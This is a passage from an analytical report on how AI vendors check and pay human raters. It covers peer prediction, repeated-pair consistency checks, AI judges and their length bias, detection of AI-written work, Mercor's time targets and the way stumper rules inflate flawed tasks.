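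A vendor could use the same method against raters who simply pick the longer answer, by comparing only pairs in which the longer answer has the same position, but it would have to think of that shortcut first. The rule also works only if some pairs are clearer than others. If raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, one person's label would no longer help to predict another's, and honest raters would earn nothing either.

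### How people respond to peer prediction

The best-known experiment on peer prediction, *Trick or Treat* (2014), had discouraging results. Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a game about Halloween. In each round, a group of players visited one of two houses with equal probability. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid them according to what they and the others had said. The instructions made clear that lying was allowed.

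Players saw the payment table and a summary of the others' past reports, but couldn't talk to each other. They received $1 plus their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. The team tested four peer-prediction rules, all based on a 2009 design by Jurca and Faltings, and compared them with a flat payment:

| Payment rule | Games analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saying "M&M's" pays most | 103 | About 46% of games ended with everyone doing so |
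| Everyone giving the same report pays most, whichever it is | 104 | 36% of games settled on "gummy bears" |
| No gain from everyone giving the same report | 103 | No game settled on honesty |
| Everyone giving the same report pays very little | 103 | No game settled on honesty |
| Flat $0.90 per round | 411 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

The first rule would have paid an average of $0.91 per round if everyone had been honest, but it paid $1.50 when everyone reported "M&M's", so it is unsurprising that players found the more profitable strategy. The result under the fourth rule is more worrying, because just 16% of players were honest throughout even though honesty would have paid $0.50 and uniform reports only $0.15. The payment table may have encouraged people to look for a strategy when they would otherwise have told the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without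 ground truth* (2024), a review of such experiments, also concludes that peer prediction made reports less truthful in this one.

This result may not apply directly to raters. The flat-pay players played alone and saw nobody else's reports, so they differed from the other players in more than how they were paid. Players also learned the type of sweet without effort, whereas a rater has to read two answers to form a preference. The experiment therefore can't show whether peer prediction makes people work harder, which was Dasgupta and Ghosh's main aim, and it didn't test their rule. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may work better when honesty takes much more effort than strategy. They also cite a more encouraging survey from 2012, in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under a related rule, the Bayesian truth serum.

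The proofs usually show that honesty gives the highest average score. That is enough only if each extra point is worth the same to the rater, which isn't always true of real pay schemes. A rater who will lose the job if their score falls below a cut-off cares about the chance of clearing it, and a strategy whose scores are lower on average but steadier may be safer. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) look for rules under which honesty gives the best chance of clearing a cut-off, wherever it is set. They find that no existing rule naturally does this without strong assumptions.

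Interest in applying these ideas to chatbot training continues. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the way a company pays for feedback determines which preferences it observes, but the peer-prediction work the survey cites dates from 2004 and 2005. An experiment in which paid raters label real preference pairs would now be more useful than another proof.

### Labelling the same pair twice

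Self-consistency checks avoid other people's opinions altogether. Liu and colleagues propose that the vendor hide some repeated pairs among a rater's tasks and count how often the two labels match. In their model,

P(same label both times) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the effort rate and δ (delta) allows for honest changes of mind. On a share δ of the pairs a rater judges with care, the second label is no better than a coin toss. Half of those tosses match the first label by luck, so a fully careful rater contradicts themselves on δ/2 of the pairs.

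If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater matches their earlier label 95% of the time, and a rater with an effort rate of 80% does so 86% of the time. An expert audit with c = 0.9 gives the same figures, so the vendor again needs about 107 repeated pairs to tell the two raters apart. But the formula for self-consistency doesn't depend on how people in general split, so the check should work equally well on close pairs, where an audit might need thousands of tasks. The self-consistency check is also fair to people who like short letters, since they only have to agree with themselves.

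The check may be more sensitive than the model implies. The model assumes that a rater either judges a repeated pair carefully both times or guesses both times. If attention instead varies independently from one time to the next, a rater with an effort rate of 80% is careful both times on only 64% of repeated pairs. Their self-agreement then falls to about 79%, and around 40 repeats are enough for the check.

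All this depends on δ being small, but people are most likely to change their minds on close pairs. Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their simulations of payment schemes. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean a δ of 0.64 if everyone was paying full attention, and a vendor would then need nearly 1,900 repeats per rater. That small experiment may be an extreme case, but 0.02 looks too low for any subjective task. Shorter gaps between repeats would reduce honest changes of mind, but would also make the first answer easier to remember and copy.

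Larger datasets also contain many reversals. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had scored nearly identical material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such comparisons. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores for reworded prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

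Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness can't explain all the reversals, because they persist among people who pass attention checks. They think many people have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up on the spot. That would lower their consistency scores, even though it would be neither low effort nor an honest change of mind in the usual sense.

Filtering out inconsistent raters also changes the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, the filter favours people for making few distinctions, which is not a sign of good rating.

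The assumption that careless raters choose at random causes even more trouble. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier label 100% of the time without reading anything, compared with 95% for the fully careful rater. Someone who reads half of the pairs and picks by length on the rest scores 97.5%. Among raters who use this shortcut, less effort produces a higher score, and a bonus for consistency would encourage more people to use it.

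Shuffling the answers before showing a pair again catches raters who always click on the first answer, because they contradict themselves whenever the order changes. It doesn't catch raters who always pick the longer answer, since they make the same choice in either order. Repetition also can't reveal an honest misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative". To catch raters who choose by length, a vendor could use gold questions in which the longer answer is clearly wrong, as Scale AI did. Just counting how often a rater picks the longer answer would be unfair, because some people read both answers and prefer the detailed one.

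## Human reviewers, AI judges and checks for AI-written work

Gold questions, agreement rates and repeated pairs all compare one label with another. They are much less useful for rubrics and written answers, because two good ones may share hardly any sentences. This work has to be read, and vendors now use both human reviewers and AI judges to read it.

### Layers of review

On a large project, a senior reviewer checks some of the other reviewers' decisions. The rater's score depends on the reviewer's approval. The reviewer's score depends on whether the senior reviewer agrees, and often on how many tasks the reviewer completes. The senior reviewer needs the AI company to accept the finished batch. So each person does best by predicting the next person's decision, which isn't quite the same as judging the work well.

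Extra layers of review help a lot if they catch different mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 tasks have a serious flaw, and each of three layers removes 70% of the flawed tasks that reach it. If the layers miss flaws independently, only about one flawed task gets through for every 200 tasks. But if all three miss the same kind of flaw, such as a made-up statute that nobody looks up, six of the 20 get through, and a fourth layer that also misses it would make no difference.

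Scoring the reviewers can push a project towards this worse outcome. Suppose one reviewer starts looking up statutes and sends back raters' answers that cite fake ones. The senior reviewer, who never looks anything up, marks these rejections as errors. The reviewer's score falls until they stop checking, and the raters learn that any citation will be accepted. The two reviewers now agree more often, but the work is worse. Vendors publish so little that it is hard to know how common this is.

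Review can also fail because there are too few reviewers. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained about Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager said Scale had once put 800 spammers on their team and that there weren't enough people to track spammers down. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly right, since a vendor can receive a lot of spam and still filter out most of it.

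### Scale AI's system in 2026

Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes a much more automated process. AI agents check every task against the project's rules, while human experts handle unusual cases and set the standards. Simple checks need only one model, but harder ones may involve searching the web or having several agents debate the answer.

Scale automatically tunes each agent's instructions by testing them on a set of ideal examples, changing the wording, and repeating, to bring the agent's decisions closer to human ones. Scale also requires the system to match expert human reviewers before using it on a project.

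Other checks on raters estimate how likely it is that a model wrote the response, look for suspicious patterns in how the person uses the site, and filter out gibberish. Scale also uses a rater's background, skills and past work to predict how well they will do on a given project, and it uses that prediction to decide what work to offer them. A rater with a low prediction may therefore see fewer projects without knowing why.

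Scale reports that the AI labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. This suggests that Scale understands what its customers ask for and seldom has to redo the work. But the number of flaws left in the data depends on how many the customers notice. If they reject only flawed data, then

share rejected = share flawed × chance that the customer notices the flaw

When customers reject 3% of the data, the flawed share is 3% if they notice every flaw, 6% if they notice half, and 30% if they notice a tenth. Customers who check for the same things as Scale's agents will notice few of the remaining flaws, because the agents have already removed most of the flaws those checks can find.

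Scale doesn't say whether the 97% refers to tasks or batches, or how much of each delivery customers inspect. Customers could learn more by planting known flaws in a sample and counting how many their own checks find, or by comparing models trained with and without the new data. Scale also scores whole datasets on things like variety and difficulty. The score is meant to predict a dataset's effect on a customer's model, but Scale gives no figures on how accurate the predictions are.

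Acceptance rates for individual workers have the same weakness. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones, admitting only those with an approval rate above 98% on their platform. In the standard version of the survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin suspected 84% of participants of using AI to answer. Presumably many of the customers who had approved these participants' earlier work either did not notice such behaviour or did not mind it.

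### How people respond to an AI judge

AI judges are popular partly because they are cheap. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an experiment in which grading all the participants' image captions with GPT-4o cost $11.67, plus a day of programming. Three graduate students did the same job for a total of $6,480, taking an average of 54 hours each.

An AI judge also applies much the same standard to everyone, as long as the vendor doesn't change the model or its instructions. This can be fairer than a panel of reviewers with different tastes, but it makes a shortcut more valuable. If a single AI judge gives long answers higher scores, every rater on the project can use that shortcut on every task, while a rater who learns that one human reviewer likes long answers benefits only when that reviewer gets the task.

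Raters don't need many tasks to find such a shortcut. If a judge passes 90% of long explanations and 60% of short ones, someone who submits 15 of each can expect a gap in pass rates of about two standard errors, which is enough to make them suspicious. A preference for length is realistic, since *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges favoured longer answers. It also cites several studies in which AI judges changed their choice when the answers appeared in a different order.

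People may change how they work even before they get any feedback. Almog and colleagues recruited 208 people through Prolific and asked each to caption 20 pictures. They told about half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. For each picture, captions in the top 30% earned a $1 bonus. Since the bonus depended on how everyone else did, participants had to rely on their own ideas of what the grader would like.

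Those who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones (251 characters on average, compared with 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds, compared with 94). Their captions scored 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower than others of the same length, whether people or GPT-4o graded them. This doesn't show that their captions were worse overall, because the extra length may have made up for some of the difference. Roughly 20% of them used outside tools, compared with about 10% of the others, but this didn't explain the lower quality, because Almog and colleagues found that captions written with outside help tended to be better.

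An AI judge may also prefer text written by AI. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human versions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

If a vendor's judge has this preference, its score will conflict with the check for AI-written text. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's explanation may get a high score but fail the check, while someone who writes in their own words may pass it but get a low score. Using a judge from a different AI company probably wouldn't help much, because Żatuchin found that models favoured their own text over other models' text by only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The models in the experiment are now old,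 and none was grading raters' explanations, so a vendor would have to test its own judge. It could use pairs of human and AI explanations that experts consider equally good.

### When raters help to train their own judge

Scale doesn't say who supplies the ideal examples used to tune its AI judge. Experienced raters and reviewers are an obvious source of these human decisions for any vendor, but using them can create a loop.

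Suppose the judge initially scores long answers slightly too high. Raters who write long answers get better scores, so the vendor promotes more of them to reviewer. The vendor then uses their decisions to tune the next version of the judge. Each time this happens, the judge and the reviewers agree more, which makes it easier for the judge to pass a test of whether it matches human experts, even though neither the judge nor the reviewers have become any better at recognising good legal advice.

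To break the loop, the vendor needs examples graded by people whose pay has never depended on the judge and who don't see its decisions before making their own. Some examples should be bad work that looks good, because a judge that passed everything would get a perfect score if all the examples were good.

The vendor should also look at which mistakes the judge makes, not just how many. Suppose two judges each disagree with experts on 10% of tasks, but one makes scattered mistakes and the other always passes long answers with fake statutes. The second is much easier to game. Comparing each judge's average accuracy with that of human reviewers wouldn't reveal this difference.

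### How many people use AI for the work

Vendors have good reason to look for AI-written work. For the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had been let go for using AI, and one said this happened "all the time". One contractor who had used AI said they had "needed a little boost", and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

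These interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The best available figures are for other online workers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues used a text classifier and keystroke records to estimate AI use in a summarising task on Mechanical Turk. The group later studied the same kind of task on Prolific.

| Study | Workers and task | Share suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
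| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summarising text | 33% to 46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, later study | Prolific, summarising text | About 30% |
| Almog and colleagues, November 2024 | Prolific, captioning pictures | About 10% with a human judge, 20% with an AI judge (any outside tool) |
| Xu and Malkin, summer 2025 | Prolific, five-minute survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, summer 2025 | Mechanical Turk, same survey | 84% |

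The platform seems to matter more than the year. Xu and Malkin suspected people of using AI if they copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using it. On Prolific, they suspected nobody in a third group of 50, whom they had asked not to use AI. That is encouraging, but the difference between four people in 50 and none could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of the participants came from closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

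Neither group represents a vendor's raters well. Those raters may earn more and have more to lose, but they also work for longer and sometimes under tight time targets. The figures are also over a year old. Xu and Malkin found no participants using an AI agent that can operate a web browser, but such agents were not widely available when they collected their data.

### Telling copied work from honest work

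Software for detecting AI-written text is not reliable enough to settle individual cases. Supervisors on Scale's Google project were advised to use one such tool, ZeroGPT, but an internal document that Cox obtained told reviewers on OpenAI work not to use any AI detector, because "They are not reliable". It also banned the reviewers from using AI, including for grammar and translation, and told them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. The signs they looked for included repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work.

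This is sensible advice about detectors, but human suspicion is also a weak basis for an accusation. Xu and Malkin had two people judge whether each participant's answers came from AI. The judges suspected six people whose copying and pasting looked innocent. Most of the six were on Prolific, where the behavioural signs pointed to only five people out of 150, so the judges may have suspected nearly as many honest Prolific participants as there were AI users in that group. They also cleared 11 people whom the behavioural signs had flagged. Nobody knows for certain whether the judges or the behavioural signs were right in any of these cases.

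Speed is a doubtful sign of AI use too. The suspected AI users took about ten minutes to finish the survey, compared with about six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish faster. Still, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of 44 surveyed researchers who had noticed AI use in their own projects named fast work as a sign of it. The paper also points out that very fast work may deserve rejection for lack of effort, whatever the cause.

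Preference labels have no writing style to check, so a vendor would need a method like the peer prediction of Zhang and colleagues, which takes a chatbot's own labels into account. In their simulation with preference pairs, where cheaters copied GPT-4, guessed or mostly gave the most common label, an honest rater outscored a cheater 85% of the time. With older methods, the figure was 65% to 70%, and it fell below 50% for some mixes of cheaters.

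A score with an 85% chance of correctly ranking a cheater against an honest rater is useful, but it would still lead to many false accusations. If the scores of honest raters and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of honest raters would catch about 43% of cheaters. If 80 of 1,000 raters cheat, the vendor would flag about 34 cheaters and 46 honest people. If 840 cheat, it would flag about 360 cheaters and only eight honest people. The same score is therefore much stronger evidence on a project where cheating is common.

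The simulation may make the method look a little worse than it is, because some of the raters it treated as honest could already have been cheating. Zhang and colleagues note that some of the original workers scored below the average cheater, and suggest cheating as one explanation. Another is that those workers happened to get difficult tasks.

Frequent checks make false accusations more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest tasks at random, 63% of honest raters will have at least one flag after 100 tasks. Requiring several flags before accusing a rater solves this only if the errors are random, because a detector will repeatedly flag someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's.

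Failing to catch workers who copy from chatbots also does harm, because the AI company pays for human judgement and gets a chatbot's. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, 30% of the apparently human answers included a request to delete it, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers. The suspected AI answers were also more alike. Most of them came from Mechanical Turk, so some of the difference may reflect who works there, but copying plausibly hides opinions a company would want to know about.

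Checks for AI use also miss people who do bad work without AI. Another contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

It seems reasonable to leave suspicious work out of a dataset on fairly weak evidence, but not to dismiss someone on the same evidence. Wrongly excluding work loses the vendor some labels, whereas an honest person who is wrongly dismissed loses their income. Researchers don't always make this distinction. Of the 44 surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues, 25 excluded suspected AI responses from their data, 17 rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment.

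Honest raters also need a way to defend themselves. The document for reviewers on OpenAI work told them not to explain why they suspected AI use, because explanations would make it easier to hide. That concern is real, but the rule leaves an innocent rater with no specific claim to answer. A vendor could keep its methods private and still let someone outside the project examine the evidence, hear from the rater and reverse the decision.

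## Time targets and rules for which tasks are accepted

A reviewer may need an hour to judge a legal rubric, but a timer can record with almost no effort how long the rater took to write it. A computer can often check just as easily whether a model failed a task. Vendors use the recorded times to set time targets and the model failures to decide which tasks to accept. Both uses can lower the quality of the data even when the measurements are accurate.

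### When a vendor measures speed but not care

A rater who grades chatbot answers to legal questions like the tenant's needs six minutes to read and grade each answer, and another four to look up the statutes. A rater who does both finishes six tasks an hour, and one who skips the lookup finishes ten. On a flat hourly wage, they earn the same. If the vendor pays $5 per task instead, the careful rater earns $30 an hour and the other earns $50. Doubling the rate to $10 widens the gap from $20 to $40. A rater willing to give up to $30 an hour to do the job properly will therefore look up the statutes at $5 per task but not at $10.

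Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the classic account of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides attention between several activities, and paying for one draws attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and don't mind how they divide it, so any bonus for the measured activity, however small, attracts all of their attention. If the unmeasured activity is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure the other activity well.

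The all-or-nothing result depends on workers having no preference of their own. Many raters take some pride in their work, so a small bonus for speed would probably change the behaviour of only a few. But the effect has the same direction, and it gets stronger as the bonus grows.

Even if a vendor refuses to pay for bad work, careless raters can still earn more than careful ones. Suppose one answer in five cites a made-up statute, and a reviewer catches every one that the rater misses. At $5 per task, a rater who never looks up the statutes and isn't paid for the misses still earns $40 an hour, while a careful rater earns $30. To make careful work pay better, the vendor would have to make each miss cost the rater more than $5 on top of the lost pay, for example in unpaid time spent on corrections.

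*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, used a stricter rule to time people doing the tasks. Two people did each task separately, and an expert sent back any work that fell short. Revision time counted towards their total, and anyone whose first attempt failed scored zero for that task, however fast they had been. This rule penalizes rushing only when it causes faults that the expert notices.

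Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured parts of the work to one person and the rest to another. One rater could check whether the statutes exist and earn a bonus for good results, while another judges the advice itself for a fixed wage. They also argue that the harder the work is to measure, the more tightly employers should restrict what people do during working hours, since a fixed wage gives people little reason to set aside other activities.

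It is less clear how much accuracy people lose by working faster. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on labelling, reports that strict limits on viewing time lower performance and satisfaction. But *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting labels suggested by AI, found almost no correlation between time and accuracy. Another of its analyses, which divided people into four groups by time, found that slower people were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, but they also changed more labels that were already right. So a vendor shouldn't assume that a slow rater is a careful one. These results also don't show that tight targets are harmless, because choosing to work fast is different from having to.

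### Time targets at Mercor

According to Mercor's *Contracts*, most of the company's contracts pay by the hour, at the same rate whatever the quality of the work. Raters who do poor work can lose future projects, but Mercor still pays them for their hours. As written, these terms are close to the fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, and Mercor combines them with the close supervision their theory would predict. Raters must run a program called Insightful, which records their working time, takes a few screenshots an hour and collects other signs of activity.

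Mercor's main reasons for this are that its clients pay for real hours of work and want that work done by the person Mercor hired, without forbidden help from AI. Both concerns are reasonable for a company that sells human expertise by the hour. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal, in the article republished by Mint, that some contractors had used AI to critique AI.

Under Mercor's *Time Tracking & Pay Policies*, a human reviewer looks at the screenshots and activity records before the company deducts any hours, and the rater gets an email with the reason and a week to dispute the deduction. But the policies warn that anyone whose hours Mercor has to reduce should not expect to stay on the project.

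Dzieza's interviews suggest that time targets can undo much of the benefit of hourly pay. A contractor he calls Chris said that colleagues would sometimes post in the project's chat that they had gone over the target on a difficult task, and would be gone the next day. Afraid of losing the work too, Chris began switching off the time tracker, Insightful, while he read the instructions. If he still ran over the target, he switched it off again and finished the task unpaid.

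Another contractor, a retail expert, had to write requests for analytics dashboards that a model could not fulfil. Her target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She also turned off Insightful, the monitoring tool meant to keep AI out of the work, and asked Copilot and ChatGPT, "How can I work this so you guys can't answer it?" Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human.

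Unpaid time can cut a good hourly rate by more than half. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in one advertisement Dzieza describes, a rater who records three and a half hours for a task earns $157.50. If the task took eight hours, the pay works out to less than $20 an hour.

Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke with said that demands rose, time targets shrank and pay fell as projects went on. The number of interviews gives this pattern some weight, but people with complaints are probably more willing to talk to a journalist. The detailed accounts of hidden hours come from only a few workers, so they are good evidence that raters work off the clock but not of how many do. Mercor's spokesperson said many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job instead of project work, which may be true but doesn't address the time targets.

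Bianet's *Humans in the machine* gives a similar account. Its main source, "Victoria", worked for a vendor the article doesn't name. She said the client sharply cut the time for each task and that raters lost their pay for any task that ran over. Meanwhile, the project's workforce tripled, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks combined. Losing all pay for a task is a much stronger incentive to finish on time than losing pay for only the extra minutes. A rater who has five minutes left and still needs to look up a statute may lose the whole fee by doing so.

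An activity tracker can also directly penalise careful work. Chris said Insightful prompted him to say whether he was working if he went a few minutes without typing. Someone reading a long statute may type nothing for 15 minutes and so appear less active than someone pasting in a chatbot's answer.

Some Mercor projects, especially those involving rubrics, pay a fixed price per piece of work and don't track time, so raters have no reason to hide hours. However, raters get nothing until Mercor has approved everything it assigned them, and they aren't paid for the extra time if a task takes twice as long as expected.

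### How hidden hours could lower the next target

Mercor tells raters to record all their work, but the time checks it lists look only for recorded hours in which the person wasn't working, not for unrecorded work. This makes sense for a company trying to avoid overcharging its clients, but it means Mercor's records could make tasks look quicker than they are.

If a vendor used such records to set targets, it could start a feedback loop. For example, if five tasks actually take 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 hours, the average is seven, and the vendor sets the target at seven hours. Raters who need longer stop the clock at seven and finish unpaid, so the recorded times are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7, which average 5.8. The vendor wrongly concludes that raters have become faster and lowers the target to 5.8 hours. If raters keep responding in the same way, the next three targets are about 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8 hours,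 and the target eventually approaches four, the time for the quickest task.

The size of the effect depends on how much time raters hide. If they recorded half of the time they worked beyond the target, the target in this example would settle at 6.25 hours. Secret use of chatbots would lower the target further, because it shortens the real time as well as the recorded time.

Neither Dzieza nor Mercor's published policies describe a vendor setting targets this way. Dzieza explains the cuts differently. When an AI company changes its instructions between batches, tasks often take longer than the vendor assumed when it quoted a price, so the vendor has to cut pay or get people to work faster. The target could therefore fall from eight hours to three and a half even if nobody looked at the recorded hours. But a vendor pricing its next contract would naturally look at how long earlier tasks took,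 so hidden hours could still affect targets through the price it quotes.

*Counting on Consensus* recommends basing hourly rates on observed completion times so that people are paid fairly. If those times leave out unpaid work, following this advice would make the underpayment permanent.

Labour economists have long studied a related problem called the ratchet effect. When an employer responds to good performance by demanding more next time, workers learn to hold back. A factory worker who could make 100 parts a day might make only 80, for fear that the employer will cut the rate per part. The employer then underestimates how fast people can work, whereas raters who under-report their hours lead the vendor to overestimate their speed.

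Competition probably explains much of the difference. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval report a laboratory experiment in which workers held back substantially when there was no competition, but hardly at all when either employers or workers had to compete. Raters compete for scarce tasks and can lose a project quickly. On a project with 5,000 people, one person's records barely affect the average, but that person may lose the work if their own recorded time runs over. Each rater therefore has a reason to record less than their full hours, even though all of them would be better off if everyone recorded their hours in full.

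A vendor could check its time targets by paying a few experienced raters for all their time on a random sample of tasks and promising that their speed won't affect future work. The method in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, which gives each task to two people and rewards the faster one, would be less suitable because a person might gain by reading the task before starting the clock.

### Why better models make stumpers worse

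A stumper is a task that a vendor accepts only if a given model fails it. This rule is meant to keep the AI company from paying for tasks its model can already do. The writer supplies a question and a reference answer, and the vendor compares the model's answer with the reference. The two can differ because the model is wrong or because the reference is wrong. A correct answer can also fail because the rubric is wrong, for example if it requires the chatbot to cite a law that no longer applies.

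Suppose writers submit 1,000 tasks, of which 50 have a wrong reference answer, and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer. All 50 flawed tasks pass the test. If the model solves 90% of the 950 sound tasks, only 95 of those pass, so 50 of the 145 accepted tasks, or about 34%, are flawed. In general,

share of accepted tasks that are flawed = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s))

where f is the share of submitted tasks that are flawed and s is the share of sound tasks that the model solves.

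| Sound tasks the model solves | Sound tasks accepted | Flawed tasks accepted | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The writers make the same number of mistakes in every row, and only the model changes. By the last row, most of the accepted tasks would teach the model something false.

The rule also favours careless writers. If the model solves 98% of sound tasks, a writer whose reference answers are wrong 1% of the time gets about 3% of tasks accepted, while one who is wrong 20% of the time gets about 22% accepted. If the vendor uses acceptance rate as a quality score, the careless writer scores about seven times higher. When the model solved only half of the sound tasks, their acceptance rates would have been about 50% and 60%.

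A careful writer has to make many more attempts as the model improves. One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had been submitting three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he was lucky to finish one. Another contractor, Katya, moved to a project nearly identical to her first, but she now had to stump the model in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. An ambiguous question or a doubtful reference answer may then be the easiest way to get a task accepted. This can happen unintentionally, because someone who revises a question until the model "fails" may stop at the first version with a mistake in it.

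The calculation is simplified, and the real share could be higher or lower. Models sometimes make the same mistake as the writer, and then the test rejects the flawed task. But questions that are hard for models are often hard for people too, so the sound tasks that pass may come from subjects where writers make more errors than usual.

### What audits of hard benchmarks have found

Contracted stumpers are secret, so outsiders can't check how many are flawed. The closest public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of problems for measuring models. Some benchmarks select problems in a similar way, although they are not contracted training data and their writers have different incentives.

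Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, is the closer match. Its organisers sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models had got it wrong. In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organisers later ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

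Either figure is consistent with writers who were fairly careful. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts at writing a question, and about 13,000 of these stumped the models. If 29% of the 13,000 had wrong answers, that is only about 5% of all attempts. This estimate is rough because it applies the error rate for two subjects to the whole exam. The true rate among the attempts could be well above 5%, because human reviewers presumably removed many wrong answers before the exam was published.

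SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. OpenAI paid software developers to remove unfair problems before releasing the set in 2024. In February 2026, it reported on a new audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at least about 16% of the full set has this fault.

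OpenAI found the high rate of faults when it looked only at the problems that current models failed, which is how a stumper rule selects every batch. The full set of 500 problems had not been chosen that way. The earlier screening also shows that one round of human checking may miss many faults. Neither audit measures the share of flawed tasks in a vendor's data, which depends on how well the vendor checks them.

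### Solving the task again before accepting it

The most direct remedy is to have a second expert solve each stumper without seeing the reference answer, and to accept the stumper only if the two answers match. Checking only after the model has failed costs the vendor least, because it then needs 69 checks instead of 1,000 in the example with the strongest model.

Suppose the second expert solves 80% of the sound tasks and gives the same wrong answer as the writer on 10% of the flawed ones. About 15 of the 19 sound tasks and five of the 50 flawed ones would remain, so the flawed share would fall from 72% to about 25%. With the weaker model that solves 90% of sound tasks, the same check would reduce the flawed share from 34% to about 6%.

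The cost also rises as the model improves. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes three and a half hours per task, each check costs $350. With the weaker model, the vendor would spend about $670 on checks for every sound task it kept, and with the stronger one about $1,590, not including the cost of writing the tasks. A third expert could recover some of the sound tasks that the second one got wrong, but would add to the cost.

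The second expert must also work without the model's help. The model's answer differs from the reference on every stumper, so an expert who copied it would disagree with every writer, and the vendor would throw away all the sound tasks. Paying the second expert for agreement would lead the vendor to keep unsound tasks if the expert and the writer could communicate or guess each other's answers.

Essays and legal advice may have no single answer to match. A second expert could instead read the model's failed answer and, before seeing the rubric, judge whether it deserved to fail. That takes less time than solving the task but relies more on the expert's taste.

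A vendor with too little money to check every task could first check those where several different models agree with each other but not with the writer. It could also pay writers for sound tasks that the model solves. Paying for these would greatly reduce the temptation to submit a doubtful reference answer, but the vendor would be buying tasks its customer doesn't want.

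## Bonuses, rankings and removal from projects

A rater whose score falls below a cut-off can lose the job, whereas a writer whose stumper breaks the rules usually loses one fee. Vendors tie raters' pay and work to their scores in several ways, and the choice affects how hard raters try, how much their results depend on luck and how they treat each other.

### What vendors do with a score

The simplest rule is a pass mark that raters must meet to continue. A worker at GlobalLogic, a vendor, told the Communications Workers of America that raters there had to be 97% accurate, although the written guidance didn't cover many of the answers they graded.

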